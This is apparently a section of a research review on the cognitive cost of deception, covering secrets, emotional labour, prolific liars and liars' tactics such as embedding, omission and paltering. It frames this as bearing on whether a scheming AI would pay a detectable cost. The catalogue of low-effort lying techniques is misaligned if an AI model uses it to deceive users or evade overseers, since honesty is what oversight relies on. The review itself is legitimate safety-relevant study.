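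Verschuere and colleagues also claimed that people do better with one good cue than with several. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, retested this claim with 549 new participants. People who rated only detail and had an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for people who considered four cues, including detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but their data were only 1.23 times as likely if the methods differed as if they did not. Without the explicit rule, people who rated only detail were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than those who used four cues. Ignoring the other cues therefore seems to matter little, but all three groups did clearly better than the usual 54%.

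The amount of detail in an account is hard to interpret as a sign of effort. A false account may lack detail because inventing it took more effort than the liar could manage, or because the liar chose to say little. Vrij and Leal give three reasons for choosing a short story, which are that it gives away less evidence, is easier to repeat consistently and is easier to tell. A liar who says only "I was at home all evening" may be using less effort than an honest man who is trying to remember what he watched on television. An interviewer might still catch the liar by the missing detail, even though he left it out to make lying easier.

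## Studies of people who keep secrets or play a part for a long time

A suspect who says "I was at home all evening" has to keep up the story until the interview ends, but someone hiding an affair or a theft may have to keep up a story for years, which is closer to a deceptive policy than to a single lie. Researchers can't assign people to lead a double life, so they have asked students to play an unfamiliar part for a few minutes, and people with real secrets how often they think about them and how they feel. What researchers know about years under a false identity comes mostly from case reports.

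These studies test for three possible effects of deception on the person deceiving: worse performance on other tasks, preoccupation with the deception when nobody is asking about it, and distress. The evidence on performance comes from experiments, while the evidence on distress is nearly all correlational. The argument about training a scheming AI depends on the effect on performance, and it is unclear whether a model has anything like preoccupation or distress.

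### Misreading other people

Someone who is busy managing their own behaviour may have less attention left for understanding the person in front of them. Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Brett Pelham studied this in 1988. According to *Thinking Backward* (Gilbert and Osborne, 1989), which sums up that work and two related papers, people who are trying hard to ingratiate themselves with someone they despise, or not to stare, may fail to correct their first impressions of the other person.

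Gilbert and Osborne's first experiment shows what such a correction involves. Forty students watched silent clips of a woman who looked very nervous. For half of them, subtitles indicated that she was telling a stranger about embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies. For the rest, the topics were dull, such as her hobbies. Students with nothing else to do judged her a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Students who were rehearsing an eight-digit number did not take the topics into account, although they all remembered them. Once they had stopped rehearsing and spent five minutes writing about her, they corrected their judgement.

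In later experiments in the series, people did not always correct their first impression. Even when they did, they could not correct the conclusions they had already drawn from it.

An embezzling accountant who is concentrating on seeming relaxed might conclude from the auditor's curtness that he suspects her, forgetting that he has been up all night with a sick child. Playing a part would then impair her judgment during the deception. But rehearsing an eight-digit number is only a stand-in for acting, and a practised actor may need much less attention to play a part than a student needs to remember the number.

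### Presenting oneself in an unfamiliar way

Vohs, Baumeister and Ciarocco (2005) proposed in *Self-Regulation and Self-Presentation* that when people present themselves in an unfamiliar way, they use up self-control and have less of it for whatever they do next.

In their first experiment, 69 students each answered 15 questions about themselves, asked by either a friend or a stranger. The experimenter told some students to seem modest and others to seem impressive, not by lying but by choosing real experiences that gave that impression. The interviewer did not know about the instruction, so this was a mild form of deception by misleading truths. Earlier research had found that people tend to be modest with friends and to talk themselves up with strangers, so half of the students were going against habit.

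Afterwards, the students multiplied three-digit numbers by hand until they gave up. Those who had boasted to a friend or been modest with a stranger gave up sooner than the others. The test statistic corresponds to a d of roughly 0.76, a large effect. Neither mood nor the length of the interview explained the difference.

Three more experiments, each with about 60 students, followed the same plan. In the one closest to lying under suspicion, students recorded a talk about themselves. Some could be themselves, while others had to seem both competent and likable. Half expected listeners trained to believe people, and the rest expected listeners trained to doubt them. Students who had to impress sceptical listeners rated the talk hardest, at 6.3 out of 10, compared with 3.4 to 4.0 in the other groups. They were also the worst at keeping a straight face during a film of mutilated and dying animals.

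The results suggest that putting on an act takes effort mainly when the act is unfamiliar. A person who presents the same flattering picture to every stranger is following a habit. If so, a long deception should take the most effort at the beginning, before the part becomes routine. This fits the finding that practice makes particular lies easier.

### What the failed replications of ego depletion change

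Vohs, Baumeister and Ciarocco explained their results with ego depletion, the theory that every act of self-control draws on one limited supply, much as exercise tires a muscle. In the usual test, one group does a task that takes self-control while a control group does an easy one, and then both groups do a second task that takes self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

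This after-effect has almost vanished in large experiments whose methods and analyses the researchers fixed in advance:

| Experiment | Laboratories | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Published in January 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Published in October 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

The first, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016), reported a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.15, so the effect may have been zero. Baumeister and Vohs objected that they had agreed to the method only under pressure and that it was not a definitive test. According to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they promised their own project with better-tested procedures. But Baumeister and Vohs (2016) also accepted that their theory needed updating.

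Vohs then led the largest of the three experiments, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30, the size the researchers had expected. When they included the participants their rules had excluded, d rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, but the data then favoured neither possibility. The 12-laboratory experiment, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), is the most favourable to the theory. Its d of 0.10 was significant, and it rose to 0.16 without participants who might have been answering at random.

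An after-effect may therefore exist, but it is tiny. With a d of 0.06, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the control group about 52 times in 100. Researchers would need roughly 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In an experiment with 69 people, only a d of about 0.48 or more reaches significance, so selective publication may have inflated the effects reported in 2005, as it may have for many cues to lying.

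These replications remove the main reason for believing the 2005 experiments, which was that their results fitted a well-established theory. They do not directly refute those experiments, because they did not ask anyone to make an unfamiliar impression. They also do not settle how hard it is to play a part while doing it. The students facing sceptical listeners did find it harder, and a task can be hard even if people recover from it within a minute.

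### Hiding something in an interview

In *The Cost of Keeping It Hidden*, Critcher and Ferguson (2014) used the same two-step design to study concealment. They asked people to do a mock interview without revealing their sexual orientation. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) explain that this was difficult because the interviewer asked heterosexual participants about their ideal dating partner, and they had to answer without using words such as "he" and "her".

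The participants then took part in what they thought was an unrelated study. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that people who had hidden their orientation did 17% worse on a test of spatial intelligence than people who had simply answered the questions. In another experiment, people who had hidden their orientation squeezed an exercise handgrip for 20% less time. Concealment also left people less restrained towards others and worse at a test of mental control.

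Two further experiments separated the effect of watching one's words from the effect of changing them. In one, some participants added false content to their answers but did not have to watch for anything forbidden. In the other, which used ordinary words instead of sexual orientation, some participants inserted particular words into their speech. Neither group did measurably worse afterwards. People who had to avoid common words such as "don't" and "very" did worse. Avoiding a rare word such as "breakfast" is easy by comparison.

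If this is right, saying something false takes less effort than constantly checking for something one must not say. The accountant would then spend little effort on the false entry itself and more on watching every conversation that comes near it. The watching would take more effort if ordinary office talk kept touching on her secret, as with "don't", than if only an audit could bring it up, as with "breakfast".

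The evidence is experimental, because people were randomly assigned to hide something, but it is weak. The impairments are all after-effects of the kind that nearly disappeared in the large replications. The figures of 17% and 20% cannot be converted into a d for comparison without knowing how much people's scores varied. An experiment can also easily miss a small drop, so the lack of one among people who added false content doesn't show that inventing things causes no impairment. A large replication of this interview would be needed to settle whether the after-effect is real and whether monitoring causes it.

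### Thinking about a secret when nobody is asking

In all of these experiments, someone hides something from a person in the same room, but people who have a secret are not doing this most of the time. *The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) therefore defines secrecy as the intention to hide information from someone, whether or not an occasion to hide it ever arises. By this definition, a man who has an affair on a business trip and intends to hide it from his wife already has a secret days before he sees her.

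Researchers sorted the secrets of 2,000 people into 38 common categories, such as theft, infidelity and a planned surprise. They then gave the list to new participants, who had an average of about 13 secrets each. In two of the studies, with 200 people each, participants estimated how often in the past 30 days they had to hide each secret from someone they were with, and how often it came to mind when that person was absent.

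| | Times hidden in a month | Times it came to mind |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 1.77 | 4.24 |
| Second study | 2.44 | 4.82 |

Across both studies, only surprises broke the pattern, perhaps because people planning one keep meeting the person it is for.

The comparison is slightly biased because most people spend more hours away from any one person than with them, so a secret has more chances to come to mind than to need hiding. The figures also rely on people's memory of a whole month. Even so, they suggest that experiments on concealment have concentrated on hiding a secret, which happens less often than thinking about one.

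Thirteen secrets that each come to mind four or five times a month add up to only about two thoughts a day. Slepian and colleagues cite research showing that people do worse at a task when their minds wander, so preoccupation with secrets could lower performance too, though at two thoughts a day the loss would be slight for most people. But these averages cover trivial as well as serious secrets, and someone who fears arrest may think about their secret almost constantly.

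Surveys cannot show that secrecy itself makes people think about something, because people also brood over debts and illnesses that everyone knows about. A 1995 experiment by Julie Lane and Daniel Wegner provides some evidence that it does. They gave people trivial secrets to keep, such as the word "mountain", and hiding a secret in conversation caused intrusive thoughts about it, according to the University of Virginia. Slepian and colleagues reasonably doubt that hiding "mountain" from a stranger is much like hiding infidelity from a spouse.

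### Whether secrets make people unhappy

For each secret, Slepian and colleagues also asked people to rate how keeping it had affected their life and wellbeing, from −6 (worse) to 6 (better). The more often a secret came to mind, the worse people rated its effect. How often they had to hide it made no reliable difference to the ratings once the researchers accounted for how often it came to mind. Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020) cite several other studies with the same pattern.

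The link is very weak. In the second of these studies, each additional thought about the secret in a month was associated with a rating about 0.02 points lower. A person whose secret came to mind ten more times a month than someone else's would rate it only about 0.2 points worse, on a scale that spans 12 points.

The difference between hiding a secret and thinking about it is also uncertain. Each additional occasion of hiding was associated with a rating 0.01 points lower (95% interval −0.02 to 0.01). The interval for thoughts was −0.03 to −0.01. The two intervals overlap, so hiding a secret may do about as much harm as thinking about it.

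It is also uncertain whether the thoughts cause the unhappiness, since unhappy people may dwell more on their secrets. Slepian and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing current secrets with 601 former ones, so that both groups had been through similar experiences. Current secrets came to mind more often, which partly accounted for their worse ratings. But people choose which secrets to reveal, and may keep the most painful ones.

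Daily records give a better idea of whether the thoughts or the distress come first. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* followed 240 people for 14 days and another 207 for a week. When a secret came to mind unbidden, people felt worse then, and in the second group they still felt worse about two hours later. They did not feel worse when they thought about the secret on purpose. This order fits the idea that the unbidden thoughts cause the distress, although something else, such as a quarrel at home, could have caused both.

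For some secrets, hiding seems to matter more than Slepian's results suggest. *Sexual Orientation Disclosure and Strategic Navigation of Interpersonal Invisibility* cites research in which actively concealing one's sexual orientation, for instance by lying about it, predicted wellbeing more strongly than not mentioning it. A gay man who keeps his orientation secret at work, and whose colleagues ask about his weekend every Monday, has to hide it more often than twice a month.

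The effect of a secret may also depend on who it is hidden from. Hayakawa, Asami and colleagues, in *Relationally specific sexual identity concealment and loneliness*, studied women from sexual and gender minorities in Japan. Concealment from friends appeared more harmful than silence within the family, which may help to keep the peace. In *Identity Threat and Coping Among British South Asian Gay Men*, men who spent the Covid lockdown with their parents said that hiding their sexuality spared them hurtful remarks, but some felt they were no longer being themselves. One said he was "playing the straight guy role" at home. Interviews like these can show what a long pretence feels like, but not how common the feeling is.

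A more striking claim about the burden of secrets has not replicated. In 2012, Slepian and three colleagues reported that people who had just recalled a big secret judged a hill in a picture to be steeper than people who had recalled a small one, as if the secret were a physical load. In 2014, Etienne LeBel and Christopher Wilbur reported that they could not reproduce the effect in two close replications with much larger samples. Slepian's group then found that the size of a secret did not reliably change how steep a hill looked, but that being preoccupied with the secret did. That finding would fit the survey results, but it relies on the same odd measure.

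Some secrets do no harm. In 2023, Slepian and colleagues reported that people felt more energised by good news they were keeping secret than by good news they weren't. A woman who has not yet told anyone about her engagement is hiding it as deliberately as an embezzler hides a theft, so if secrecy itself were draining, she should be tired too. What people are hiding, and what they fear would happen if it came out, may therefore explain much of the distress.

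### Faking feelings at work

Many people play a part for a living. A flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger is surface acting, or showing a feeling she doesn't have. If she tries to feel sympathy for him, perhaps by imagining that he is afraid of flying, she is deep acting.

*On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (2011), by Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe, combined 95 studies of such work. Surface acting, and the clash between felt and required emotions that leads to it, correlated with exhaustion and other signs of poor wellbeing at 0.39 to 0.48, a much stronger link than the one between secrets and unhappiness. The correlations with job performance were slightly negative, between −0.20 and −0.05. So people who fake their feelings a great deal tend to be much more worn out than their colleagues but only a little worse at their jobs.

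Most of this evidence is correlational too. Exhaustion may be the reason a flight attendant has to fake her smile, and a badly run airline could produce both tired staff and rude passengers. The same people usually report both how much they fake and how tired they are, so a gloomy outlook could raise both ratings.

Deep acting was only weakly linked to poor wellbeing, although it also involves managing one's feelings for an audience. This may be because an attendant who has talked herself into sympathy now feels what she shows, just as a liar who has come to believe his own story no longer has to hold back the truth.

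## Surveys and tests of who lies often and who lies well

Most people in timed tests take longer to lie than to tell the truth, but there may be exceptions. If some people lie often without extra effort, then that effort is not a necessary part of lying. Surveys have found a small group of people who lie very often, but it is much less certain whether they find lying easy.

### A few people tell most of the lies

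The popular claim that people lie once or twice a day comes from *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), in which 77 students recorded an average of about two lies a day in diaries and 70 other adults recorded one. Serota, Levine and Boster tested the claim on a larger sample in *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), asking 998 American adults how often they had lied in the past 24 hours as part of an online survey that also covered unrelated consumer products. The question covered any intentional attempt to mislead, so some answers probably included deception without a false statement.

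The mean was 1.65 lies, in line with the diaries, but about 60% of people reported none. Just 53 people, or 5.3% of the sample, told half of the lies, nearly 16 each. Without them, the mean would fall to about 0.87. Most people therefore lie less often than the usual figure of one or two lies a day suggests, and a few lie far more often.

The survey covered only one day, however, so it would miss most people who lie once a week. In the diary study, 76 of the 77 students told at least one lie over a week. The survey is therefore evidence that most people lie seldom rather than never.

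In *A Few Prolific Liars*, Serota and Levine (2014) reanalysed a British survey in which 2,980 adults estimated how many lies they told on an average day. The mean was 2.08 and the median was 1. To separate prolific liars from everyone else, Serota and Levine used the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a period if they happen at a constant average rate. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals its mean. The survey's variance was 3.57² ≈ 12.7, about six times the mean, so people could not all have been lying at the same rate.

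Serota and Levine then removed the most frequent liars until the variance roughly matched the mean, which left people who told up to four lies a day. The 9.7% they removed averaged 9.2 lies a day and told about 43% of all the lies. This method can't establish their conclusion that prolific liars are a distinct population, because cutting the top off any widely spread distribution eventually brings the variance down to the mean, even if people differ only by degree. When Serota and Levine applied the method to the American survey, the cut-off fell at three lies a day and 17% of people counted as prolific.

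To test whether people who report many lies in a day lie often or are just having a bad day, Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan had 632 people record their lies every day for 91 days. They reported more than 116,000 lies, or about two per person per day. About three quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (2021), where Levine works. About 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than 15. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation, and changes from day to day accounted for the other 42%. Frequent lying therefore seems to be a lasting habit for a few people.

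Other surveys found a similar pattern. Bushwick, in *Big Liars Are Truthful about Lying*, describes a survey of more than 500 psychology students in Amsterdam. Debey, De Schryver and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,005 people aged 6 to 77. The figures below for their survey come from the British Psychological Society's *How do lying skill and frequency change through life*.

| People surveyed | Reported no lies | Most frequent liars |
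|---|---|---|
| American adults | 60% | 5% told half of the lies |
| British adults | 24% | 10% told about 43% |
| Amsterdam students | 41% | 5% told 40% |
| People aged 6 to 77 | about half | 9% told more than half |

### Whether people are honest about lying

All of these figures are self-reported. In the American survey, about ten people reported 23% of all the lies, so a few joking or careless answers could inflate the result. Shame could have the opposite effect by making people report fewer lies than they told.

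Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014), in *Being honest about dishonesty*, compared what people said about their lying with how much they cheated. Some of the Amsterdam students privately rolled a die under a cup and could earn more by misreporting the result. They reported more high numbers than chance would produce, so some must have cheated. Students who admitted to more lies in daily life also reported higher rolls. Serota and Levine give the correlation as 0.39, so admitted lying accounted for about 15% of the variation in reported rolls. This is a fairly strong link for a test that can't distinguish a student who lied about rolling a six from one who rolled it.

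The result suggests that people who admit to lying a lot are more dishonest, but not that everyone who claims to be honest is. *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty* (University of Amsterdam, 2013) reports that frequent liars had more psychopathic traits, such as being manipulative and insensitive, and suggests that this is why they have no trouble admitting to their lies. If so, surveys may miss frequent liars who are ashamed of lying, and therefore exaggerate the link between frequent lying and psychopathic traits.

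### Whether some people are harder to catch

A person who lies often can still lie badly. *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012) measured skill by having 51 adults play a game in groups of five or six. On each turn, a player turned over a card with a topic, such as banning smoking in public places, and an instruction to give either their real opinion or the opposite. The player spoke for about 20 seconds while the others judged whether the opinion was real. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

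A speaker can succeed in this game just by seeming honest. If the others believe nine out of ten of her lies and nine out of ten of her true statements, her lies work, but not because she tells them especially well. Wright and colleagues therefore calculated how well the judges could tell each speaker's lies from her truths:

d′ = z(share of her lies judged false) − z(share of her truths judged false)

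Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the judges could not tell her lies from her truths. Across the whole game, players judged 57.1% of lies and 48.9% of truths to be false, which gives a d′ of about 0.21.

Players who were better at catching lies were also harder to catch, with a correlation of −0.35 between how well they caught lies and how easily they were caught. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues) reports a correlation of −0.47 among 75 new players. Since the result appeared twice, it probably reflects a real difference in skill. But each player made at most 20 statements, and nobody was retested on another day to see whether the same people were still hard to catch.

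Intelligence and empathy were not reliably related to this skill in the first experiment, where every correlation with intelligence was below 0.19. But only 31 players took the intelligence test, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link. Wright and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that people differ more in how detectable their lies are than in how well they detect lies. People differ most in how honest they seem, whether or not they are lying, so many apparently skilled liars may simply have an honest manner.

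Players in the first game took 6.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.6 seconds to start a true statement (d = 0.73). In the second, they took 5.5 and 4.1 seconds. Delays this long are rare in interviews, and probably appeared here because players did not know the topic, or whether they would have to lie, until they turned over the card. Even with these delays, the judges were right only 54% of the time in the first game and 51% in the second.

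Players with a smaller delay were somewhat harder to catch. The correlation between the delay and d′ was 0.26 in the first game (p = 0.07) and 0.24 in the second (p = 0.04). The delay therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how easily others catch a player.

### Memory, self-control and age

If lying requires working memory and response inhibition, people with more of both should lie better. The evidence for this is clearest in young children. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* describes a game in which a child sees someone hide a reward in one of two containers. A robber, who will keep the reward if he finds it, then asks where it is. Three-year-olds typically fail to mislead him, while four-year-olds mislead him easily. In another study, four-year-olds with better inhibition were better at keeping their later statements consistent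 with their lie.

Working memory may matter for lying in older children. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* describes an experiment by Alloway and colleagues, who left children aged six and seven in a room with the answer to a question and told them not to look. Children who looked and then lied had better verbal working memory than children who looked and admitted it, but similar working memory for images and positions. Some children who admitted looking may have been able to lie but unwilling to, so the comparison doesn't separate ability from willingness.

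The results for adults are less consistent. The same review describes an experiment by Caudek and colleagues that measured inhibition with a stop-signal task, in which people respond quickly but must hold back when a signal appears. Participants' scores were unrelated to their performance on a Sheffield Lie Test. However, they were no slower when lying than when telling the truth, so the test showed little extra effort that inhibition could explain. Fenn and colleagues found that people whose inhibition was already under heavy demand seemed more trustworthy than people under less demand, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Brennan and Hutchison's finding that attentional control was related to the speed of lying but not to detection suggests that mental abilities may make lying quicker without making it more convincing.

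Inhibition improves in childhood and declines later in life, so the ability to lie might follow the same course. *From junior to senior Pinocchio* (2015) gave a timed lie test to 1,005 people aged 6 to 77. Their performance rose and then fell with age, as did their inhibition in a stop-signal task. This fits the theory, but performance on many other mental tasks follows the same pattern. The study also compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how any one person's ability changes.

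Older people also report fewer lies. In the American survey, the link between age and lying was weak but reliable (a standardised regression coefficient of −0.18, which can be read much like a correlation). Prolific liars in the British survey were 39 on average, compared with 45 for everyone else. *Pathways to honesty* attributes the usual decline in lying after early adolescence to maturity, moral development and better problem-solving. Older adults may therefore lie less for reasons other than finding it harder.

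### Whether frequent liars find lying easier

Among the 50 violent offenders whom Verschuere and in ´t Hout tested, men who chose to lie more often had smaller lie effects, with a correlation of −0.38 for reaction time and about −0.3 for errors. Practice could have made lying easier for these men, or men who already found lying easy may have chosen to do it more.

A third possible explanation is the design of the test. Each man had to lie on 40 trials and tell the truth on 40, and could choose on another 40. A man who never chose to lie therefore lied on a third of all trials, while the most frequent liar lied on about 61%. Training experiments have shown that the mix of lies and truths in a session can change the lie effect. The correlation may therefore be a product of the test and not reflect how much these men lied in daily life.

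In the second experiment by Wright and colleagues, people who considered lying more acceptable were harder to catch (r = −0.25). The researchers suggest that these people had practised lying more, but the experiment did not measure how often anyone lied. People who get away with lying may instead come to see it as acceptable. The correlation was also one of 20 between personality and performance in the game, and one of the 20 would be expected to reach significance by chance.

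Prolific liars in the British survey did not seem unusually good at lying. They told about seven times as many lies a day as everyone else. About 13% had lost a job because of lying, compared with 1.5% of the others, and 20% had lost a partner, compared with 5%. The comparison is rough because the losses are counted over a lifetime and the lies are a daily average, but many prolific liars clearly do get caught.

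People may also lie more because lying bothers them less. In experiments by Jones and Paulhus (2017), people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to cheat even at serious risk of punishment. Among the offenders, the third with the most grandiose and manipulative traits lied on 31% of the trials where they had a choice, compared with 10% for the third with the fewest. Some of the frequent liars may have been choosing at random out of boredom, although they made no more errors than the others.

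Yet psychopathic traits hardly predicted how much effort lying took. Among the offenders, their correlation with the lie effect was −0.11 for reaction time and −0.07 for errors. With only 50 men, the true correlation for reaction time could plausibly be between −0.38 and 0.17, so it remains possible that these traits make lying moderately easier. In the second game run by Wright and colleagues, psychopathic traits were also almost unrelated to how easily others caught a player's lies (r = −0.06). People with these traits may be more willing to lie without being better at it or needing less effort.

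Guilt does not clearly distinguish frequent liars from other people either. In the British survey, 29% of prolific liars and 27% of the others said they felt guilty after telling a lie. Prolific liars may feel less guilt about each lie, since they tell so many more, but respondents were not asked about individual lies.

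## What liars say they do to keep lying easy

Experimenters usually tell participants when to lie, and often what to lie about. Outside the laboratory, people can choose a deception that takes little effort. Researchers have asked students, mock suspects and prisoners how they do this. The tactics these people describe can make it easier to invent a story, remember it, keep it consistent or hold back the truth, but few help with all four.

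### Planning ahead and keeping it simple

In *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2007), 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect about a staged crime. According to Hartwig's doctoral thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), 60.5% of the guilty suspects had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 37.5% of the innocent ones. The guilty suspects described various strategies, such as keeping their story consistent or giving plenty of detail, while the innocent ones mostly said they had told it as it happened. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, liars most often said they had kept their story simple.

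Planning lets a liar invent a story before anyone is waiting for an answer, and training experiments suggest that even a few minutes of rehearsal can help. Keeping the story simple leaves less to invent and remember, and fewer details that could contradict each other. It doesn't make holding back the truth much easier, because a short false story can hide as much as a long one.

### Borrowing from real events

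Liars can also avoid inventing by describing something that really happened at another time. Leins, Fisher and Ross asked people to describe a period truthfully, picked out a notable event, and then asked them to lie about it in any way they liked (*Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports*, 2013). In the first study, with 35 participants, 67% of liars substituted another event from their own lives, as did 86% in the second study, with 22 participants. They mostly used details that were recent, frequent and routine. For example, a man hiding a trip to the casino might describe his weekly trip to the supermarket.

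A liar who describes a real event from another time doesn't have to invent or memorize details, because he already remembers them and they already fit together. But they may not fit the time he has moved them to, and he still has to avoid mentioning the casino.

Criminals describe similar methods. Strömwall and Willén (2011), in *Inside Criminal Minds*, interviewed 35 prisoners and identified 13 strategies. They also identified each prisoner's main strategy, and the most common were staying close to the truth, giving nothing away and having no strategy at all. Many prisoners also mentioned eye contact, which probably saves no effort, since some interviewers demand it to make lying harder.

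In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) asked 194 people online to rate their ability to deceive from 1 to 10 and tick the verbal tactics they used. People who rated themselves 3 or lower counted as poor liars, and those at 8 or higher counted as good liars.

| Tactic | Poor liars (51) | Middle group (75) | Good liars (68) |
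|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the story clear and simple | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| Tell a plausible story | 33% | 48% | 63% |
| Put the lie inside a true story | 26% | 35% | 65% |
| Give details nobody can check | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Be vague or avoid details | 55% | 47% | 31% |
| Invent everything | 4% | 8% | 9% |

Hardly anyone reported making up an entire story. Embedding, which means putting a lie inside a true story, most clearly separated self-rated good liars from poor ones. The liar then has to invent only the false part. Details that can't be checked also help a liar stay consistent, because no outside record can contradict them. "I went for a walk alone" is safer than "I went to the gym" if the gym records visits.

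The evidence for differences between the groups is weaker than it appears in the table. The good liars ticked about 4.0 tactics each and the poor ones 2.4, so confident people may simply have ticked more boxes. When people described their strategies in their own words, before seeing the list, the groups gave similar answers. People who rated themselves as better liars were also not reliably more likely to have told an embedded lie in the past 24 hours (r = 0.14, p = 0.051).

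Embedding may not save much effort either. In 2023, Letizia Caso and colleagues, in another paper called *Cues to deception*, asked 78 students to describe a memorable day. A third told the truth, a third lied about either the morning or the afternoon, and a third lied throughout. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were:

| Account | Difficulty of interview | Effort spent preparing |
|---|---|---|
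| True | 25 | 42 |
| Half true | 46 | 70 |
| False throughout | 50 | 54 |

Students who told half-true stories found the interview about as hard as those who lied throughout, and they put more effort into preparing for it. But the researchers had them switch between truth and falsehood at midday, whether or not this made a convenient story, while a real liar can choose the smallest change that works. The students told to lie throughout also estimated that only 75% of what they said was false, so they may have been mixing lies with truth too.

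### Leaving things out

Omission makes lying easier still, because the speaker has nothing to invent and no false details to remember. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2025) add in *Omission Lies* that omission gives investigators no false leads to check, and that someone who gets caught can claim to have forgotten.

In one experiment, 152 people followed a man who met one person in a shopping centre and another in a park. Some participants then had to hide one or both meetings from an interviewer. The researchers expected slips to be most likely when people described what happened just before and after a meeting. Yet none of the 49 people who had to hide both meetings mentioned either one.

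Leaving something out did affect the rest of the story. Even in parts that everyone described truthfully, participants who left something out mentioned fewer complications than honest participants. These complications included getting too close to the man and pretending to use a phone. The participants who omitted something may have been keeping their stories simple. They reported doing so more than honest participants did, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

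Liars who use these strategies still have to do one main thing, which is hold back the truth. Critcher and Ferguson's experiments on concealment suggest that this may be the demanding part of lying.

Being vague also leaves a liar with less to make up and reduces the risk of contradiction, but it invites follow-up questions. Self-rated poor liars used vagueness more than self-rated good liars did. This may be because it works badly, or because people who expect to lie badly prefer to say as little as possible.

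### Misleading with the truth

Suppose a car has twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. The seller truthfully replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. This is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of true statements to create a false impression, in this case that the car is reliable.

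Researchers asked 184 executives on a negotiation course how they misled people. By their own account, in some or most of their negotiations, 52% paltered (misled people with true statements), 57% left a false belief uncorrected and 21% lied outright. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say this survey is the only study in the paper for which she helped collect data, and the fourth does not know.

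In an online experiment, 550 people played the car's seller and could earn a dollar by making the sale. An honest answer gave them a 30% chance. Half could lie instead, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them lied. The other half could palter instead, which raised the chance only to 60%, yet 71% of them did.

A seller who palters has no false fact to invent or remember, and no record can contradict her. She still has to avoid mentioning the breakdowns and find something true that will mislead the buyer, which may take more thought than saying "no". The experiment didn't test this, because participants chose between prewritten messages. Participants' preference for paltering seems to have come from conscience. They rated it as much more ethical than lying (d = 1.39), and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in how often they misled the buyer.

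### One evening told four ways

On Thursday evening, the embezzling accountant ate noodles with her sister, went back to the office for an hour to alter the accounts, and walked home. An investigator asks her what she did that evening.

She could invent everything and say she saw a film at the Odeon with her friend Clara, had pizza at a place nearby and took the bus home. That gives her five details to remember: the film, the cinema, the friend, the pizzeria and the bus. Each detail also has to be compatible with the other four, which makes 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. For example, the pizzeria has to be open when the film ends.

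If she really did all this on Tuesday, she can describe Tuesday and claim it was Thursday. Only the date is then false. The other five details already fit together, but each has to fit the new date. For example, the cinema has to have shown the film on Thursday, and Clara can't have been abroad that day.

She could also say "I had noodles with my sister and walked home", which is true but leaves out the office. She doesn't have to invent anything, but she has to remember what she left out and make sure the time dinner ended and the time she got home don't reveal it.

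Finally, she could evade the question by saying "I don't keep a diary of my evenings", which is also true and gives her nothing to keep consistent.

| Version | To invent | To remember | To keep consistent | To hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full invention | 5 details | 5 details | 10 pairs of details | the whole evening |
| Tuesday moved to Thursday | 1 date | 1 date | 5 details with the date | the whole evening |
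| One omission | nothing | 1 gap | 2 times | 1 hour |
| Evasive answer | nothing | nothing | nothing | the whole evening, briefly |

The exact numbers depend on how finely one divides the story, leave out evidence such as card payments, and apply only until the next question. If the investigator asks "Did you go straight home?", leaving something out is no longer enough, and she has to lie, evade or find a misleading truth. If she evaded his first question and he repeats it, she has only postponed the work of answering it. With the story borrowed from Tuesday, she could answer many questions about the film and the pizza, but a call to Clara would expose the lie.

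### Whether deceiving is ordinary problem-solving

Deceiving may not be inherently harder than honesty if people can usually find an easy way to do it. McCornack, Morrison and colleagues (2014) take this view in *Information Manipulation Theory 2*, which treats deception as a kind of everyday problem-solving. A speaker wants something, but revealing part of what she knows would get in the way, so she looks for something quick and workable to say. Often she only has to leave that part out. Most of this happens without conscious effort, as it does when people speak honestly.

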